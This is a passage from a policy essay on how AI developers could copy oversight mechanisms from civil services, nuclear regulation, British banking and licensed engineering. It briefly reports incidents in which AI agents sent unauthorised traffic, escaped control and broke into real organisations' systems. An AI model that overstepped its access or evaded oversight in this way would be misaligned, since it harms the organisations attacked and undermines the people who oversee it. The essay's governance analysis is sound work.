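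Public law also gives officials an easy way to refuse improper requests. A government agency may do only what the law empowers it to do, so an official can say "I have no authority to do that". A company may do anything the law doesn't forbid, so if an executive tells an engineer to make a model favour one customer's political views, the engineer may have no rule to cite and have to argue from her own conscience.

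People harmed by an agency's decision can often ask a court to review its reasons, and American freedom of information law lets anyone request its records. Neither right applies to a private developer. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliament that AI companies published most of their research until about five years earlier and now release very little. Courts can still hold developers to account after something has gone wrong. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the attorney general had to sue to get evidence that a public agency would have had to keep and, in many cases, disclose.

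Officials also have more job security than AI staff. In an extract on New Learning Online's page *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, Weber describes how bureaucracies try to create a "right to the office", with regular disciplinary procedures instead of dismissal at a superior's whim. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge's idea of a "public service bargain", in which officials accept a deal that makes their lives more predictable. AI staff have nearly the opposite deal, since they may get rich but most American employers can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. This makes r, what someone loses by refusing an order, much higher for them.

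Governments change slowly, which gives people time to object. Caputo describes a revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air that took three years, drew 700,000 comments and changed one number. The checks at AI developers have to work much faster than the government checks they imitate. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from its AI agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Two months would be quick for a government inquiry, but at an AI developer a new model can replace the one under investigation in that time.

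Finally, a tax office has no competitors, so it loses little by giving a cautious official another month, whereas every delay sets back a developer in a race.

### Where companies do better

Companies can remove bad staff faster than civil services can. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that dismissing a permanent federal employee for poor performance typically took six months to a year, and sometimes longer. An AI developer can dismiss someone in an afternoon. That speed is useful when an employee is stealing model weights, but it also lets the company dismiss an employee who asks awkward questions just as quickly.

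Developers can also afford the experts they need. A government that can't match pay packages of $5 million a year will struggle to hire anyone who understands the newest models. Skilled researchers can also leave a company whose conduct they dislike, because they can easily find another job, whereas a specialist in tax law may have only one possible employer.

Competition can expose failures as well as cause them. Customers compare models, and outside researchers look for faults in them. A failure disclosed by one company can also prompt another to check its own work. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A government department with no equivalent elsewhere seldom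 gets such a prompt. However, customers who readily notice that a model writes bad code are unlikely to notice that nobody watched it during training.

### Bureaucracies fail too

The comparison also assumes that civil services work well, but many people who know them disagree. *Civil service a victim or a villain* contrasts two views, which can both be true of the same department. A politician thinks officials form an unaccountable class concerned with its own survival, while a former civil servant thinks politicians have imposed so many reports and checks on officials that they can't solve real problems.

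The economist William Niskanen gave the first complaint its best-known form in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget and is the only one who knows what the agency's work costs. Suppose that a legislature values Q safety inspections at 100Q − Q², and that each inspection costs 60. The public gains most from 20 inspections:

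value − cost = (100 × 20 − 20²) − (60 × 20) = 400

The agency instead makes an all-or-nothing offer of 40 inspections for a budget of 2,400. The legislature values 40 inspections at exactly that amount, so it accepts. The agency does twice as many inspections as it should, and the public gains nothing overall.

Real legislatures can investigate costs and reject an offer. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap also found in 1989 that American officials' pay depended little on how fast their agencies grew, which weakens the motive Niskanen attributed to them. But his model is a fair warning about anyone who both requests money and controls the information used to judge the request. A safety team could exaggerate a danger to get more computing power, and a research team could exaggerate how much a new model needs. Niskanen's remedy was to have agencies compete, and a board could similarly ask two teams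 to estimate the cost of the same test.

Regulators can also end up serving the industry they regulate, which economists call capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that regulation is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any new AI rules to suit themselves and thinks general law on fraud and harm is usually enough. Capture is a real danger in an industry with so few companies. But most lawsuits begin after someone is hurt, so they would do little about a stolen model, which nobody can take back.

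Officials have also carried out terrible orders efficiently. Weber observed that a bureaucracy normally keeps working for whoever takes control of it, even an occupying enemy. Before the Second World War, the Dutch official Jacob Lentz designed an identity card that was extremely hard to forge. His government turned it down, but the German occupiers accepted it. Lentz introduced it very diligently and helped register the country's Jews, about three-quarters of whom the Nazis and their helpers murdered. Historians generally describe him as more a perfectionist than a convinced Nazi. Merit and discipline made officials like him more useful to the occupiers, and nothing on Weber's list required them to stop.

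The United States has meanwhile been removing some of the protections that make its civil service worth copying. Caputo reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ended a 90-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. A rule issued in February, which the president put into effect in June, lets the government dismiss at will the holders of some career posts that influence policy. The government has also ordered large staff cuts.

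The court case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, one of two agencies that Caputo had earlier suggested as models for how AI developers could protect their safety reviewers. A company can still copy the old protections, because the ruling limits Congress, not companies. It would then be giving its safety staff more job security than the US government now gives some of its own regulators.

### Three closer models

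Nuclear operators, banks and licensed professionals resemble AI developers more than a ministry does, because many of them work for profit. None has a mandate from voters, but the law has given each of them some of what AI developers lack.

| | US nuclear plants | UK banks | Licensed US engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves individuals | A federal regulator, for control-room operators | Regulators for senior managers, the bank for other key staff | State boards |
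| Main duty to the public | Keep to the plant's licence | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules | Put public safety first |
| Who can halt the work | The regulator | The regulators | The engineer, by not signing |
| What outsiders can see | Many inspection reports | Penalties, but few inspection findings | Disciplinary decisions |
| Pressure from rivals | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

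US nuclear operators jointly set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. An experienced operator on the team can tell when a control room is sloppy, even if the paperwork is perfect. The institute shares the grades privately with the heads of all the companies, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

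Peer pressure has needed the backing of a regulator. The institute's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives left.

Competition didn't ruin this system. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not deteriorated at nuclear plants sold to companies that had to compete in electricity markets, and had improved on some measures. This is encouraging for AI, but AI developers have far more secrets to hide from one another's inspectors than even competing nuclear companies do.

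The commission also tests and licenses the people who operate the reactor, and they have to keep passing tests. An AI developer needs no outside approval to choose who may start its largest training run.

### Named responsibility in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish bankers because so many had shared in each decision. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, is meant to prevent this. Regulators must approve each senior manager as "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. Each manager signs a statement of his or her responsibilities. Regulators can punish a manager when the bank breaks a rule in his or her area, but only if they prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

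The bank itself must check every year that other staff who could do serious harm are still fit for their jobs. It must ask their previous employers about misconduct over the past six years. It must also make a non-executive director responsible for protecting whistleblowers.

The evidence that the regime works is weaker than *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) suggests when it calls the regime a "proven precedent" for making directors responsible for cyber security. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but banks have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. All banks joined the regime on the same day, so researchers have no similar British banks outside it to compare them with. Regulators have also fined few senior managers, which could mean managers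 behave better or that cases are hard to prove.

Two of those cases would be useful precedents for AI. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired. He kept his job, but banks learned from the case that a chief executive can't respond to an anonymous complaint by trying to identify its author. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, formerly the chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not made sure that a supplier was ready before the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and the move locked many of them out of their accounts. An AI executive who accepted a team's word that its test environment was secure might similarly be asked whether they should have checked.

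The drawback is that people become defensive when they may have to answer for a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. In 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's administrative burden.

### A duty above the employer

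Licensed professions place some duties above an employer's orders. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put public safety first. Where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, an unlicensed manager can't sign instead. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design.

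A licence is especially useful against an executive who keeps asking until someone says yes. Suppose that each engineer has an 80% chance of refusing to sign a false test report, independently of the others. An executive who can ask ten of them will find a willing one with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the threat of losing their licences raises each engineer's chance of refusing to 98%, the executive succeeds only about 18% of the time, and up to ten people know what he wanted.

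But most American states don't require a licence for engineers who work in-house for manufacturers. Software engineers have shown little interest in licensing. A national licensing exam for them, introduced in 2013, attracted only 81 candidates before the examiners dropped it in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery had opposed licensing years earlier because the field had no settled body of knowledge to test, and a licence would give false assurance. This objection applies even more strongly to AI safety, where researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is deceiving them. A licensing board could test whether someone understands statistics and the duty to report, but it could not yet certify that they know how to make a model safe.

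### What the law could require

Legislators can't give a company's staff a civil service ethos, but they could copy several civil service rules. For example, they could require each large developer to tell a regulator who is responsible for training, release, security and the accuracy of safety reports. This would cost little, and it would make it obvious when the same executive is responsible for both progress and the tests that may delay it.

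A rule could also require developers to pass on findings of serious misconduct to a person's next employer, as British banks must. AI staff change jobs so often that a dishonest engineer could otherwise start again with a clean record. The rule would be dangerous if the person had no right of reply, because a company could use it to blacklist someone it had dismissed for raising concerns.

Individuals could be made liable for knowingly giving a regulator false test results, as they are in the US nuclear industry. An executive who ordered a false report would then be asking someone else to risk a penalty that the company doesn't control.

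Under German law, an official who doubts that an order is lawful must object to her superior, and then to the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, she must carry it out and is no longer responsible for it, unless it is recognisably a crime or violates human dignity. She can demand the confirmation in writing. A similar right would help an AI engineer who doubts an order but isn't certain enough to refuse it, since many managers would reconsider such an order before putting it in writing. The right should cover orders that endanger the public as well as illegal ones, because little of what a developer does is illegal.

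Requiring the government to approve individuals before they take a post is riskier to copy. A government that can decide who is "fit and proper" to run an AI company can also reject people for their politics. The danger is greater in the United States since the *Slaughter* ruling, which makes it easier for a president to dismiss a regulator who approves someone the president opposes. Any such power would need narrow written criteria and a right of appeal to a court. Personal duties that a court enforces afterwards are safer for now, although they can't stop an unsuitable person from getting the job.

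### Supervisors who can talk to staff

Banks and nuclear plants also have outside supervisors who follow one company closely all year. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banks. The teams could demand documents, attend meetings and question employees. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work. He says frontier AI meets that test because written rules for AI go out of date quickly and the industry is small enough to supervise closely.

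Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to bank examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the features of bank supervision that are missing. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps both sides know in advance, and can finally halt something, such as a product or a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

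Gyges (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few people, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it says itself that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should neither hold equity in a developer nor depend on it financially. That is a good rule, but it doesn't cover friendship. Gyges wrote a month before METR's access began. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval answers part of the criticism but doesn't give METR any power to act.

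Assessors' access to staff matters most to an employee with a concern. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research's team may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI says that the assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But an employee who wants to report that her manager buried a test result needs to be able to talk to the assessors without the company being told first.

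METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A law could go further by letting any employee or contractor speak to an outside supervisor alone and forbidding the company to ask what they said. The supervisor should also choose some people at random for interviews, so that being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as a whistleblower.

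Supervisors who spend years inside a company may start to see things its way. Carmen Segarra, a New York Federal Reserve examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues and said she was fired in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. An agency supervising AI developers should probably move its staff sooner, since the developers could offer them several times their salary.

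Supervisors may also see a problem and not act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank failed that same month, but never used its strongest powers. The regulator later asked for new ones, including a senior managers regime like Britain's. For AI, fixing some consequences in advance would help. For example, a developer might be barred from starting a larger training run while a serious warning had gone unresolved for more than 60 days.

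It would be much harder to find supervisors than to pay them. Twenty supervisors for each of five developers, at $1 million a year per supervisor, would cost $100 million a year, which the companies could pay through a compulsory levy. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. But the hundred supervisors would have to understand the models and prefer supervising a developer to working for one.

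The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. In the United States, that team would be independent of the companies but perhaps not of the president. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract instead. The developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would hire the supervisors and hold a short list of powers to stop work. American banking began similarly, when the New York clearing house examined its own members and expelled those that failed. But a developer can leave a contract when it becomes inconvenient, so legislators would eventually have to make the arrangement binding. They could protect the supervisors from political pressure by having them send the same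 findings to the government, legislators from both parties and the developer's board.
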